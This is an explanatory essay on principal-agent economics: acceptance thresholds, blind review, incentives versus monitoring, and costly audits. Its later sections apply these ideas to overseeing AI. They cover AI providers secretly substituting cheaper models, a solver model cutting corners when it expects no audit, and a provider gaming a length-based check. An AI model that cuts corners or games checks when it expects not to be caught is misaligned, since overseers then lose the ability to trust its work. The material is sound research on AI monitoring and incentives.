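Few organizations toss coins over proposals, but some have procedures with a similar effect. Guo and Shmaya point to a 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers by Marc Ross, which describes a hypothetical employee who has several ideas for cutting a heater's energy costs but can advocate only one. Division headquarters decides on projects below $1 million, but a larger project must go to a corporate committee and needs enthusiastic support from several managers, who care more about new markets than about saving energy. The employee therefore proposes a small project. The lower chance of approval for larger projects offsets employees' tendency to favour them.

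Random refusal also has to be final to help the principal. A contractor that can submit another design the next morning has little reason to fear a random refusal. Armstrong and Vickers show that if the agent can propose its next project after a random refusal, the principal does at least as well with a fixed rule.

### Would the principal really refuse?

If the contractor proposes a design worth 20 to the firm with a pass mark of 50, the firm's own rule requires it to refuse and get nothing, but it would rather have the 20. A contractor that foresees this ignores the pass mark and proposes its favourite design. When their preferences are opposed, the firm's average then falls from 61 back to 25, so the pass mark helps only if the contractor believes the firm will enforce it.

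Guo and Shmaya also consider a principal that can commit to choosing nothing but can't commit to passing over the better of two proposals. When such a firm sees both A and C, it always takes C. The contractor knows this and leaves C out, so the firm loses the benefit of allowing two proposals and is back to the two-tier rule for a single proposal.

A promise to accept projects can be just as hard to keep. A principal that agrees to accept some bad projects, to encourage the agent to search, will want to refuse them once the agent proposes them.

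### Standards that can't be fixed in advance

A firm can write "worth at least 50" into its rules only if it can measure what a design is worth. The quality of a research paper or a musical performance is partly a matter of judgement, and the evaluator decides what is good enough after seeing the work. Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, study an evaluator who sees an imperfect sign of quality and can't commit to an acceptance standard, but can decide in advance whether to learn the worker's ability.

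They find that an evaluator who knows the agent's ability sets the standard too high for low-ability agents and too low for high-ability ones. Suppose, for example, that the firm accepts a module if it thinks the module is more likely than not to be sound. Its test is right 80% of the time for both sound and faulty modules. The firm expects 90% of a star contractor's modules to be sound, but only 15% of a novice's.

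| Who wrote the module | Chance that it is sound after a good test result | Chance that it is sound after a bad test result |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 97% | 69% |
| Novice | 41% | 4% |
| Unknown, equally likely to be either | 82% | 22% |

When the firm knows who wrote the module, it accepts the star's work even after a bad result and refuses the novice's even after a good one. Neither contractor gains anything by doing better on the test. If the firm doesn't know the author, the test decides, and both have a reason to take care. (In a full model, the firm's expectations would also adjust to how much care each contractor takes.)

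Hiding the author's identity thus partly makes up for the missing commitment, because the evaluator can't make allowances for a reputation it doesn't know. But it also discards information that would help the evaluator choose the best work. Taylor and Yildirim find that evaluators prefer blind review when most agents are able, when acceptance is worth a lot to the agent, or when the sign of quality is precise. *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) explains two of these conditions. When most agents are able, encouraging effort matters more than sorting good work from bad, and when the sign of quality is precise, knowing the agent's ability adds little.

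Blind review is still a substitute for commitment. Droege notes that in Taylor and Yildirim's model, an evaluator who could commit would sometimes reject work it knew was good in order to strengthen the incentive to make an effort.

Two field studies of academic reviewing suggest that hiding names discards little useful information. *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (Uchida, 2025) reports on experiments at a computational neuroscience conference, where blind scores predicted the quality of papers as well as scores from reviewers who saw the authors' names. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* found that the two kinds of score were similarly good at predicting whether a submission would later be published. Both results concern the choice between finished works, so they don't show whether blind review made anyone work harder.

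### What makes a refusal believable?

The simplest way to make a refusal believable is to have a replacement available. If another contractor can supply a design worth 50, the firm does better by refusing anything worse. When preferences are opposed, the firm then averages 67, slightly more than with the pass mark alone, because it gets the replacement whenever nothing passes. Droege assumes that an orchestra can always hire a substitute from an agency, so turning down an applicant doesn't leave a chair empty.

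A replacement is useful only if there is time to get it. Suppose the other contractor would now finish after the shop opens, and its design would be worth only 20. The firm will then accept anything worth more than 20, and its average drops from 67 to 44. A contractor who understands this may wait until close to the deadline to propose a design. The firm can protect itself by asking for designs well before it needs one.

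Published standards help in a different way, by making it obvious when the principal has given in. They can also give the decision to someone who isn't tempted to give in. An official whose legal duty is to protect consumers has no reason to approve a merger that harms them, however much it would raise profits. That may be another advantage of giving a competition authority a test that is narrower than society's real goal.

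A principal without a replacement can still build a reputation for refusing. If the firm turns down a design worth 49, it loses that amount today. With opposed preferences, a pass mark that contractors believe in is worth about 36 on each later order. If accepting the design would destroy that belief for good, the firm should refuse it as long as it expects at least two more orders. With unrelated preferences, the pass mark is worth only about 16 per order, so the firm would have to expect at least four.

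The later orders don't have to go to the same contractor. Guo and Shmaya point out that a principal can build its reputation across different agents and very different projects, as long as others can observe its decisions. The employee in Ross's example had learned what the committee was like by watching what happened to colleagues' proposals. A firm that turns down designs privately gets much less benefit from its strictness, because the next contractor doesn't hear about the rejections.

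## When can judging the result replace watching the work?

A contractor who expects the firm to reject bad work still responds only to what the firm can judge. Judging the module can replace watching the contractor if the firm can judge it soon, the verdict depends more on the contractor's conduct than on luck, the check covers everything the firm cares about, and the contractor has enough to lose. Many jobs don't meet all four conditions.

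### Twenty-two buyers and a warehouse

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes the parts division of a large company. The 22 people in its purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped those items employed about 1,400 people.

In the purchasing department Ouchi describes, a buyer asked three or four manufacturers for a price, considered how reliable each had been, and placed an order. Buyers didn't need to know how the factories worked, because the department could sample the goods on delivery. In the warehouse, foremen watched people pick and pack, asked them why they were doing a job in a particular way, and checked each worker's output at the end of the day. Ouchi argues that the warehouse couldn't copy the purchasing department because many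 of its tasks had no market price, some needed teamwork, and its manager had no easy equivalent of sampling a delivery.

The headcounts exaggerate the difference, since most of the 1,400 were moving goods, not supervising anyone. The manufacturers presumably had foremen too. The company avoided paying to supervise factory workers partly because the manufacturers, who stood to lose its business, had a reason to supervise them.

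Organizational researchers call monitoring "behaviour control" and judging results "output control". In Ouchi's framework, the choice between them depends on whether the manager can measure the result and whether they know which steps produce a good one.

| | The manager knows the right steps | The manager doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| **The result is easy to measure** | Either method (Apollo moon programme) | Judge results (fashion boutique) |
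| **The result is hard to measure** | Watch the work (tin-can plant) | Neither (research laboratory) |

Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique's owner can judge each buyer by counting sales and markdowns. A tin-can plant can watch the work instead, because the cans will be fine if every worker and machine follows the right steps. It's an odd example, since a tin can is also easy to inspect. In a laboratory, neither judging the result nor watching the work is effective, so the company hires scientists whose long training has taught them to share its values, and mostly trusts them.

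### Salary or commission?

In *Control*, Eisenhardt (1985) tested similar ideas on small shops in a shopping centre near San Francisco. Of the 95 shops she approached, 54 gave usable answers. Sales staff earned a salary or an hourly wage in 33 of these, and commission made up at least 30% of their pay in the other 21.

The best predictor of how shops paid their staff was task programmability, Eisenhardt's term for how far an employer can specify the right behaviour in advance. She measured it by how much service customers received, how much effort they put into choosing, how long a sale took and how long staff took to learn the job. Shops tended to pay salaries where customers mostly served themselves and commission where staff gave long advice. Salaries were also more common where managers could easily watch the staff and where the business was too small to run a commission scheme cheaply.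 Uncertainty, measured by competition and business failures in each line of trade, had the weakest effect.

A model using these variables together classified 45 of the 54 shops correctly. Guessing "salary" every time would have got 33 right. Eisenhardt fitted and tested the model on the same shops, so it would probably be less accurate on new ones.

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, extended the list of variables to eight.

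| The more there is of this... | ...the more attractive it is to pay for |
|---|---|
| Information about the agent's conduct | Conduct |
| Uncertainty about the result | Conduct |
| Dislike of risk by the agent | Conduct |
| Dislike of risk by the principal | Results |
| Conflict between their goals | Results |
| Ability to specify the right behaviour in advance | Conduct |
| Ease of measuring the result | Results |
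| Time they have worked together | Conduct |

The last row is debatable. Eisenhardt reasons that a principal gradually learns about an agent and becomes better at assessing its conduct. But an agent that expects years of further orders also has more to lose from a rejection, which makes it easier to rely on results.

Surveys like the one in the shopping centre show which contracts people choose. Eisenhardt acknowledges that researchers who use such surveys assume people choose the most efficient contract and don't test that assumption directly.

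### Results that arrive too late

A company can eventually measure the success of a scientific discovery, but Ouchi notes that this may take ten, twenty or even fifty years. By then the scientist may have retired. The same problem affects the tax module if an error is found only in an audit several years after delivery.

The firm could hold back the fee until it knows the result, but a delayed payment gives the contractor less incentive. At an interest rate of 10%, $10,000 paid in ten years is worth about $3,900 today. For a rejection to cost the contractor as much as losing $10,000 now, the firm would have to promise about $26,000 in ten years, or about $67,000 in twenty. The contractor would also have to pay its programmers in the meantime, and it might reasonably doubt that the firm would still be there to pay.

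Most principals therefore judge an early sign of quality, such as test results for software or published papers for research. This avoids the delay, but the early sign usually misses some aspect of quality.

### Results that leave something out

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill what the tests covered. A model with only one kind of effort can't produce the outcome opponents feared, so Holmström and Milgrom have the agent divide its time among several tasks.

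Suppose the tax contractor can spend time getting the module through the firm's tests or making the code clear enough for the firm's own programmers to maintain. The firm can measure test results but not clarity. For a flat fee, the contractor is content to work 100 hours and doesn't mind how it divides them. The module's value to the firm is $8 times the hours spent on tests times the hours spent on clarity, so the module is worthless if either task gets no hours.

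With a flat fee, the firm asks the contractor to split 100 hours evenly between tests and clarity, and gets a module worth 8 × 50 × 50 = $20,000. If the firm adds a bonus that rises with the test results, every hour spent on clarity costs the contractor money. The contractor perhaps works 140 hours instead of 100, but it puts them all into the tests, so the module is worth 8 × 140 × 0 = $0.

Holmström and Milgrom prove a general version of this for a builder renovating a house. If the unmeasured part of the job is essential, and measured and unmeasured work draw on the same pool of effort, the best of the contracts they consider has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus. That is plausible for many teachers and craftsmen, but less so for an anonymous supplier the firm will never deal with again.

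When extra work on one task only partly displaces the other, a smaller bonus may be worth paying. For one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus for each unit of measured effort is

(*a* − *kb*)/(1 + *rvh*).

Here *a* is the value to the firm of one more hour on the tests, *b* is the value to the firm of one more hour on clarity, and *k* is how many hours of clarity work the contractor drops for each extra hour on the tests. In the denominator, *r* is the contractor's dislike of risk, *v* is the variance of the luck in the test results, and *h* is how steeply the contractor's costs rise as it does more testing.

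Suppose luck plays no part, *a* is $100 and *b* is $120. If each extra hour on the tests displaces half an hour of clarity work, the best bonus is $40. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −$20, which means paying less for better test results. But a contractor could easily fail some tests on purpose, so the firm's best option is to offer no bonus. If clear code is also easier to test, so that each extra hour on the tests brings a quarter of an hour more clarity work, the bonus should rise to $130.

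A right to reject distorts effort in the same way, but only until the contractor is confident the work will pass. If spending 40 of 100 hours on testing guarantees a pass, the contractor has no reason to spend the other 60 on tests. A stricter pass mark requires more testing, which leaves fewer hours for other work. This counts against very strict marks, even though they can reduce the contractor's rent.

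Holmström and Milgrom also consider remedies other than pay. An employer can make a task more attractive by rewarding it or by restricting competing activities. They predict that a salesperson on commission will have more freedom to do personal business at work than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to keep selling. An employer can also give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. For example, the firm could pay one contractor by results to write the module and pay another a fixed wage to tidy and document it.

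Field evidence from electronics companies fits this account. These companies can sell through their own staff or through independent representatives on commission. In research that Holmström and Milgrom cite, Anderson and Schmittlein found that the best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales, for example because several people had worked on the same deal. In-house staff were also more common where work other than selling, such as promoting new products, was important.

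### Luck, and not knowing what to order

Standard theory predicts weaker outcome-based incentives in riskier businesses because risk-averse agents want a premium for bearing risk. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, reviewed tests of this prediction and found little support for it.

| Who was paid by results | Weaker incentives where risk was higher | No clear relationship | Stronger incentives where risk was higher |
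|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 studies | 5 studies | 3 studies |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Franchised outlets | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for part of the crop, kept a larger share where returns were more variable. Companies in riskier trades were also more likely to franchise an outlet, which leaves most of the profit with whoever runs it.

Prendergast's explanation starts with a construction company that has long experience in Canada and almost none in Armenia. In Canada, headquarters knows how to run a project, so it makes most of the decisions, checks that the manager carries them out, and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, headquarters can see whether the manager is busy but not whether the manager is doing the right things, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties pay to the project's profit.

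In the simplest version of the model, the agent can work on either of two activities. They look equally promising to the principal, but the agent knows which is better. The agent also slightly prefers one of them for reasons of its own, and will choose that one unless its pay depends on the result. If the value of each activity is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the better one is worth on average σ/√π (about 0.56σ) more than one picked at random.

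Suppose measuring the result costs $10 more than watching the agent's effort, and the agent's private preference is too small to matter. Paying by results is worthwhile once σ exceeds about $18. With three activities to choose from, the gain rises to about 0.85σ, so σ needs to exceed only about $12. Prendergast concludes that complex jobs can be especially well suited to paying by results if a good overall measure exists. In intermediate cases, the principal can rule out the least promising activities, let the agent choose among the others, and monitor effort.

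The choice therefore depends on the kind of uncertainty. Luck favours monitoring because it makes the result a poor guide to how the agent behaved. But monitoring is less useful when the principal doesn't know the right action, which favours judging the result. The shopping-centre survey fits this distinction, since the employer's ability to specify the job mattered much more than the riskiness of the trade.

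Prendergast accepts that bearing risk is costly but denies that this cost always outweighs other considerations. The studies he collected rarely recorded how much discretion the agents had, so they can't confirm that delegation explains the pattern. His argument also depends on the result being measured honestly. If accounts are easier to doctor in Armenia than in Canada, paying by reported profit could be a worse choice in Armenia, even if headquarters knows very little about building there.

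### Agents with too little to lose

According to Ouchi, the managers of the Apollo programme could have relied on results, since it would have been obvious whether the capsule had returned. They had hundreds of ground controllers monitor every step because a single failure would have been intolerable. No penalty for a contractor could have matched the loss of a crew, and refusing to pay after a disaster would have done little good.

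In less extreme cases, a principal can give the agent more to lose by making it an owner. Holmström and Milgrom report that chains such as McDonald's and Burger King ran about 30% of their outlets themselves and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept what remained after their costs. Managers of company-owned outlets did nearly the same job but typically had no explicit incentive pay.

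The franchisee also gains or loses when the value of the outlet changes. A franchisee who neglects the kitchen or annoys regular customers loses money later, even if this month's sales look good. A company manager with a large sales bonus and no stake in the outlet would have less reason to protect its value. Holmström and Milgrom argue that this is why the chain keeps the manager's incentives weak.

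Truck drivers who own their trucks are in a similar position to franchisees, because they bear the cost of hard driving. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), George Baker and Thomas Hubbard used US government truck surveys from 1987 and 1992 to study what happened when monitoring became cheaper. Between the surveys, haulage companies were installing on-board computers that recorded how drivers drove. Where the computers spread, fewer drivers owned their trucks, especially on long hauls. Drivers of company trucks also drove better with a computer on board. Companies chose which trucks to equip, so this wasn't an experiment, but it suggests that cheap monitoring can replace an incentive that comes from ownership.

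### Substitutes and complements

In trucking, ownership and the computer both encouraged careful driving, so a company that had one had less need of the other. Small shops in Eisenhardt's survey used supervision in place of commission, because commission was expensive for them to administer and their managers tended to be better placed to watch the staff. Eisenhardt also cites a laboratory experiment by Conlon and Parks in which principals who could monitor their agents used less performance pay. Outcome-based incentives and monitoring are substitutes in cases like these, where both influence the same behaviour.

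Judging the result and watching the work are complements when watching covers something that the result leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom observe that factories seldom pay by the piece, and those that do often monitor quality carefully. Without that monitoring, workers would make more pieces, but worse ones. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward finishing on time, while contracts for renovating homes seldom do, although delays can be miserable for the homeowner. Holmström and Milgrom's explanation is that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. If homeowners who can't do this rewarded finishing on time, they would risk getting a kitchen that was finished on time but badly built.

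Paying for results also requires a check when agents report the results themselves. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) ran an experiment at a company whose employees telephoned people to ask for donations. Employees earned more when they reported more pledges, so they could gain by inventing some. The company called back some of the supposed donors, and the researchers varied how much of this checking employees faced. A significant fraction of employees cheated more when they were less likely to be caught, as economic theory predicts. But a substantial proportion didn't respond to the change, and employees' views of how the company treated them helped to explain the difference. The call-backs tested claimed results, so they weren't monitoring in the narrow sense, but the bonus would have been much easier to exploit without them.

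Another field experiment with fundraising calls, *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, covered more than 6,500 calls by over 80 workers. Paying workers based on their performance relative to colleagues raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also caused considerable cheating and led workers to sabotage one another. An employer who looked only at each worker's total could miss the sabotage or mistake its victims for poor performers.

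## What if checking the result is itself costly?

The firm's automatic tests cost almost nothing to run, but they miss faults that an engineer would find in a day of reading the code. If every delivery needs that engineer, the firm spends on inspection what it saved by not monitoring the contractor. A right to reject saves money only when a good check is cheap or the firm needs to check only rarely. The problem gets worse when AI agents produce modules faster than engineers can read them.

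### Which reports need an audit?

Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) gave economists their standard model of costly checking. An investor funds a business whose profit depends on luck. Only the owner knows the profit unless someone pays for an audit, which reveals it exactly. The owner can lie about the profit but can't affect it, so the model concerns hidden information rather than hidden effort.

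In years without an audit, the investor has to receive the same amount whatever the profit was, because the owner would otherwise report whichever figure led to the smallest payment. Townsend shows that, under some conditions on the cost of audits, the best contract requires an audit only when profit falls below a certain level. With an ordinary loan, for example, the borrower repays a fixed sum, and nobody examines the accounts unless the borrower defaults. Insurance with a deductible is similar, since the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim.

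Unlike a borrower, who gains by pretending to have done badly, a contractor gains by pretending that the module works. By the same logic, the firm should check claims of success. If the contractor admits that the module fails on partial refunds, the firm can usually believe the admission.

The investor can deter lying by auditing only some reports of a bad year. Suppose the business earns 100 in a good year, of which the owner owes the investor 60, and 40 in a bad year, of which the owner owes 20. The investor audits half of all bad-year reports and takes everything from an owner who lied. In a good year, an honest owner keeps 40, while one who lies has an equal chance of keeping 80 or nothing, which also averages 40. A risk-neutral owner therefore gains nothing by lying, and the investor spends half as much on audits as it would by checking every bad-year report.

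An owner who dislikes risk needs less deterrence. If the owner's satisfaction rises with the square root of money, auditing about 29% of the bad reports is enough. Townsend proves that random audits can beat fixed ones and calls this a major criticism of the simpler, non-random model. A footnote in the same paper considers an owner who regards losing everything as infinitely bad. Any chance of an audit deters this owner from lying, so the investor can always save money by auditing a little less. But if the investor never audits, the owner is free to lie, so there is no best audit rate.

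### A cheap check before an expensive one

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies customers who can't see which model an AI provider is running, so the provider is tempted to substitute a cheaper one. The customer first gets a free but crude sign of quality, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for a better check. An *adaptive contract* sets in advance when the customer will pay for that check and what the provider will earn in each case.

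In the paper's simplest example, the cost of inspection eliminates the entire gain from delegating. The provider can run a worthless model for nothing or a good one at a cost of 1. The good model's answer is worth 2 to the customer, so together they could gain 1. The free check reveals nothing, and a full inspection costs 1. Without inspection, the provider runs the worthless model. With inspection, the customer spends 1 on inspecting and 1 on covering the provider's cost, which uses up the entire 2.

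*Clause for Concern*, an earlier version of the paper by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, contrasts this with the usual model, in which the principal sees the outcome for free. In that model, paying the agent a suitable share of the outcome guarantees the principal at least 1/*n* of the possible gain, where *n* is the number of actions open to the agent. If the principal has to pay to see the outcome, nothing guarantees it any gain.

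Random inspection seems to solve this problem. The customer could inspect one answer in ten, pay 10 for each inspected answer that proves good, and pay nothing for the rest. The provider still expects 1 from running the good model, but the average inspection cost drops to 0.1, so the customer keeps 0.9. If the customer inspects one answer in a hundred and pays 100, it keeps 0.99. Saig and colleagues prove that a customer who can commit to such a scheme can always get closer to what it would keep if inspections were free, by inspecting less often and paying more for each inspected answer that proves good.

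Nobody signs contracts like this because the promised payments eventually exceed any budget, and a provider with even a slight dislike of risk won't work for a tiny chance of a huge payment. The customer's promise to inspect also isn't believable, because a customer who owes 100 for a good answer if they inspect it, and nothing if they don't, will prefer not to inspect.

A best contract exists again if we assume, more realistically, either that the customer can't commit to how often it will inspect or that inspection can only lower the provider's pay. In the example, either assumption leaves the customer with nothing again. For instance, if inspection can only lower the fee, inspecting half the answers requires a fee of 2, which the customer pays for every good answer. Saig and colleagues found other cases in which random inspection still saves money under these restrictions.

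They also calculated adaptive contracts from published test results. In a question-answering exercise, the provider could choose GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the costly one was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. They valued a winning answer at $2.

Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it further, but inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for each winner. GPT-4o then becomes the provider's most profitable choice, and the customer gains $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the closest non-adaptive contract. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could exploit a rule like this by adjusting the length of its answers.

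The other exercise used 500 real software bugs from a benchmark called SWE-Bench and six OpenAI models, of which GPT-5 was the best. The customer could run two tests and then choose whether to run eight more. When tests are cheap, the customer does best to run the extra eight only if both early tests pass. This fits the earlier result that a principal who can only withhold the fee should investigate successes. As tests become more expensive, the customer does better to investigate only if both early tests fail, and eventually not to investigate at all. A good model rarely fails both, so the switch probably saves money because the customer runs the extra tests less often.

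No provider took part in either exercise. The figures show what a profit-maximizing provider would do at the assumed prices if the customer had enough bargaining power to impose the contract.

### Who makes the auditor audit?

A firm often leaves the checking to someone else, who also needs an incentive to check. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a *solver* that does the work and an *auditor* that decides whether to send it for a full examination. Their model is an inspection game, which game theorists have long used to study policing and arms control.

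Let p_align be the probability that the solver behaves well and p_audit the probability that the auditor calls for an examination. The auditor earns r_catch for exposing bad work, loses r_fp for a false alarm over good work, and pays r_audit for each audit. Its expected gain from an audit is

(1 − p_align) × r_catch − p_align × r_fp − r_audit.

The solver gains Ω by cutting corners. It receives r_A if the work is good or is not audited, and only r_M if an audit finds bad work. The solver therefore does better by cutting corners whenever Ω is greater than p_audit × (r_A − r_M).

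Neither side can settle into a fixed habit. If the auditor always audits, the solver behaves. The auditor then finds nothing and stops auditing, which tempts the solver to cut corners again. The only balance is one in which both act unpredictably and neither can gain by changing:

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

p_audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

Suppose the auditor gains 1 from a catch, loses 0.2 on every audit, and loses a further 0.6 on a false alarm. In equilibrium, the solver then behaves well with probability 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. If the solver gains 0.3 by cutting corners and the penalty gap r_A − r_M is 1, the auditor audits with probability 0.3/1 = 0.3.

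If the principal doubles the penalty gap, the audit rate halves to 0.15 and the solver's conduct doesn't change. The harsher penalty makes the solver more careful at first. The auditor then finds less and audits less, until corner-cutting is as common as before. To improve conduct, the principal has to change the auditor's rewards.

| Change from the starting values | Good conduct | Audits |
|---|---|---|
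| None | 50% | 30% |
| Penalty gap rises from 1 to 2 | 50% | 15% |
| An audit costs 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 56% | 30% |
| A false alarm costs 0.2 instead of 0.6 | 67% | 30% |
| A catch earns 2 instead of 1 | 69% | 30% |

If the principal could bind the auditor to examine 31% of the work, the solver would always do better by behaving. With one extra audit in a hundred, the solver would behave 100% of the time instead of 50%. But every audit would then be a false alarm, and the auditor would lose 0.8 on each, so the principal would have to pay for audits that find nothing.

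### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues point out that systems that learn gradually don't generally settle at the balance in the formulas, so they tried changing the rewards during training. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, as both solver and auditor. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor saw the program and either accepted it or wrote one test that it expected the program to fail.

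A separate controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently led to good results. A correct program counted most, a bug that the auditor caught counted about half as much, and declining counted a little. A bug that the auditor missed counted heavily against the pair.

| Training method | Share of all attempts that were wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
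| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed reward for correctness only | 60.8% |
| Fixed, more detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

These figures come from problems the researchers held back from training. On 400 tasks from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards produced wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained with the fixed reward for correctness.

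Much of the improvement on LiveCodeBench came from declining to answer. The solver was right more often when it answered, but it solved fewer tasks than the solver with the fixed reward. By the researchers' own measure of value, it did worse there than the untrained model. When they trained a solver alone and rewarded it for declining, it declined almost every task.

Each method had only one training run, and the experiment used executable tests to determine whether a program was correct, but most work has no such tests. The experiment also doesn't show how larger models would respond. A stronger solver would make fewer mistakes, and the theory predicts that auditing declines when there are fewer mistakes to find. The solver might also make mistakes too subtle for a 7-billion-parameter auditor to catch.

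### When errors become rare

People who review an AI system's work face the same problem as the auditor. Suppose careful review costs a reviewer 1 per task and catches every error, and the firm pays a bonus only for errors caught. To make careful review worthwhile, the bonus must be at least 10 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and at least 100 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, a better AI system can make human oversight so expensive that a sensible manager gives up the oversight. The manager might delay adopting the system, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one because it keeps reviewers alert.

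The firm's loss depends on what it can observe. If it can tell when the reviewer has caught a real error, it pays the bonus of 100 on only one task in a hundred, so the average cost is still 1 per task. But the reviewer goes unpaid for long stretches and has a strong reason to report errors that aren't there.

The firm's cost rises sharply if it can see only whether the final result is right. A reviewer who approves everything is then right 99% of the time, so by the earlier condition on effort, the fee must be 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. This fee is no larger than the bonus for catching an error, but the firm now pays it on every correct result, for work that costs the reviewer 1.

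Bastani and Cachon recommend using AI systems with predictable weaknesses. Suppose errors still occur on 1% of tasks, but all of them fall within a tenth of the tasks, and the reviewer knows which tenth. The error rate there is 10%, so the fee falls from 100 to 10, and the firm pays it only on those tasks. The average cost per task drops from 100 to 1.

### Planting errors

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any scheme that pays for accuracy, the necessary pay rises without limit as the AI's errors disappear. Their result covers random spot checks, test questions with known answers, and comparisons between reviewers. If payments are proportional to accuracy and the reviewer is risk-neutral, the necessary pay grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is now the AI's error rate. Other schemes might slow this growth.

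The proposed remedy is for the firm to plant errors. It replaces the AI's output with a wrong answer on a small share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one they correct. A lazy reviewer who accepts the AI's output without checking it always fails a sentinel task, but would usually pass an ordinary test question because the AI usually gets those right.

If one task in twenty contains a planted error, a bonus of 20 covers the reviewer's cost of 1 per task. The average pay is 1 whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.01%. In the version where reviewers choose how careful to be, Yin and colleagues find that the best level of care satisfies

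*ρμ*(*b*)*q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

Here *ρ* is the share of planted errors, *μ*(*b*) is what the bonus *b* is worth to the reviewer, *q*(*e*) is the chance of catching an error with effort *e*, and *c*(*e*) is the cost of that effort. The primes denote the effect of a little more effort. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the equation.

To use the scheme, the firm must either control what the AI shows the reviewer or have a stock of tasks on which the AI fails, and it must know the right answers to the tasks it plants. Reviewers must know the rules and be unable to spot a planted error without actually checking. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, which look natural but may run out. Their model also assumes that all reviewers are alike and that the firm knows how effort affects their accuracy.

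Tests of the method used data from an opinion survey and from protein research to estimate a statistic from labels that reviewers had checked. For equally precise estimates, the method cost about 80% less on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. The reviewers were simulated to follow the model's assumptions about effort, so the savings don't show that real people would respond this way.

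Experiments with bonuses for people have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate by completing at least six ratings with 80% accuracy. Without AI help, they averaged 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The bonus didn't help raters who had AI assistance either. Perhaps the raters were already trying, or 80% was too hard to reach. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI. But people completed fewer tasks, and the bonuses could make them rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were.

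### When should a reviewer stop checking?

Checking stops being worthwhile at some error rate even for a reviewer who bears the full cost of mistakes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who needs 5 minutes on average to find an error that is there and 10 minutes to fix it. An error that slips through costs 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate exceeds

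5/(600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%.

Above this threshold, a better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through, because the reviewer checks less as the AI improves. About 0.85% of tasks still go out with an error. To establish with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below the threshold, somebody would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors.

A reviewer who overrates the AI stops checking too soon. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This isn't direct evidence about people, but in a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people also made less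 effort when the AI's prediction was confident. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in theory that when workers overrate an AI, making it more capable can reduce what the two achieve together.

The reviewer seldom bears all of the time lost to a mistake. If only 60 of the 600 minutes fall on the reviewer, the error rate above which checking is worth the reviewer's time rises from 0.85% to 10%. Even a perfectly informed reviewer will then accept work without checking it from an AI that is wrong one time in eleven.

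*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this gap between worker and institution. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the output, or pass the output on unchecked. In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

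The table applies these values to a worker who needs 2 units of effort to do the job. A thorough check takes this worker 1 unit and finds only 23% of the AI's errors.

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.5 | **6.9** |
| Uses AI and checks thoroughly | 71% | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Uses AI without checking | 65% | **3.1** | 4.9 |

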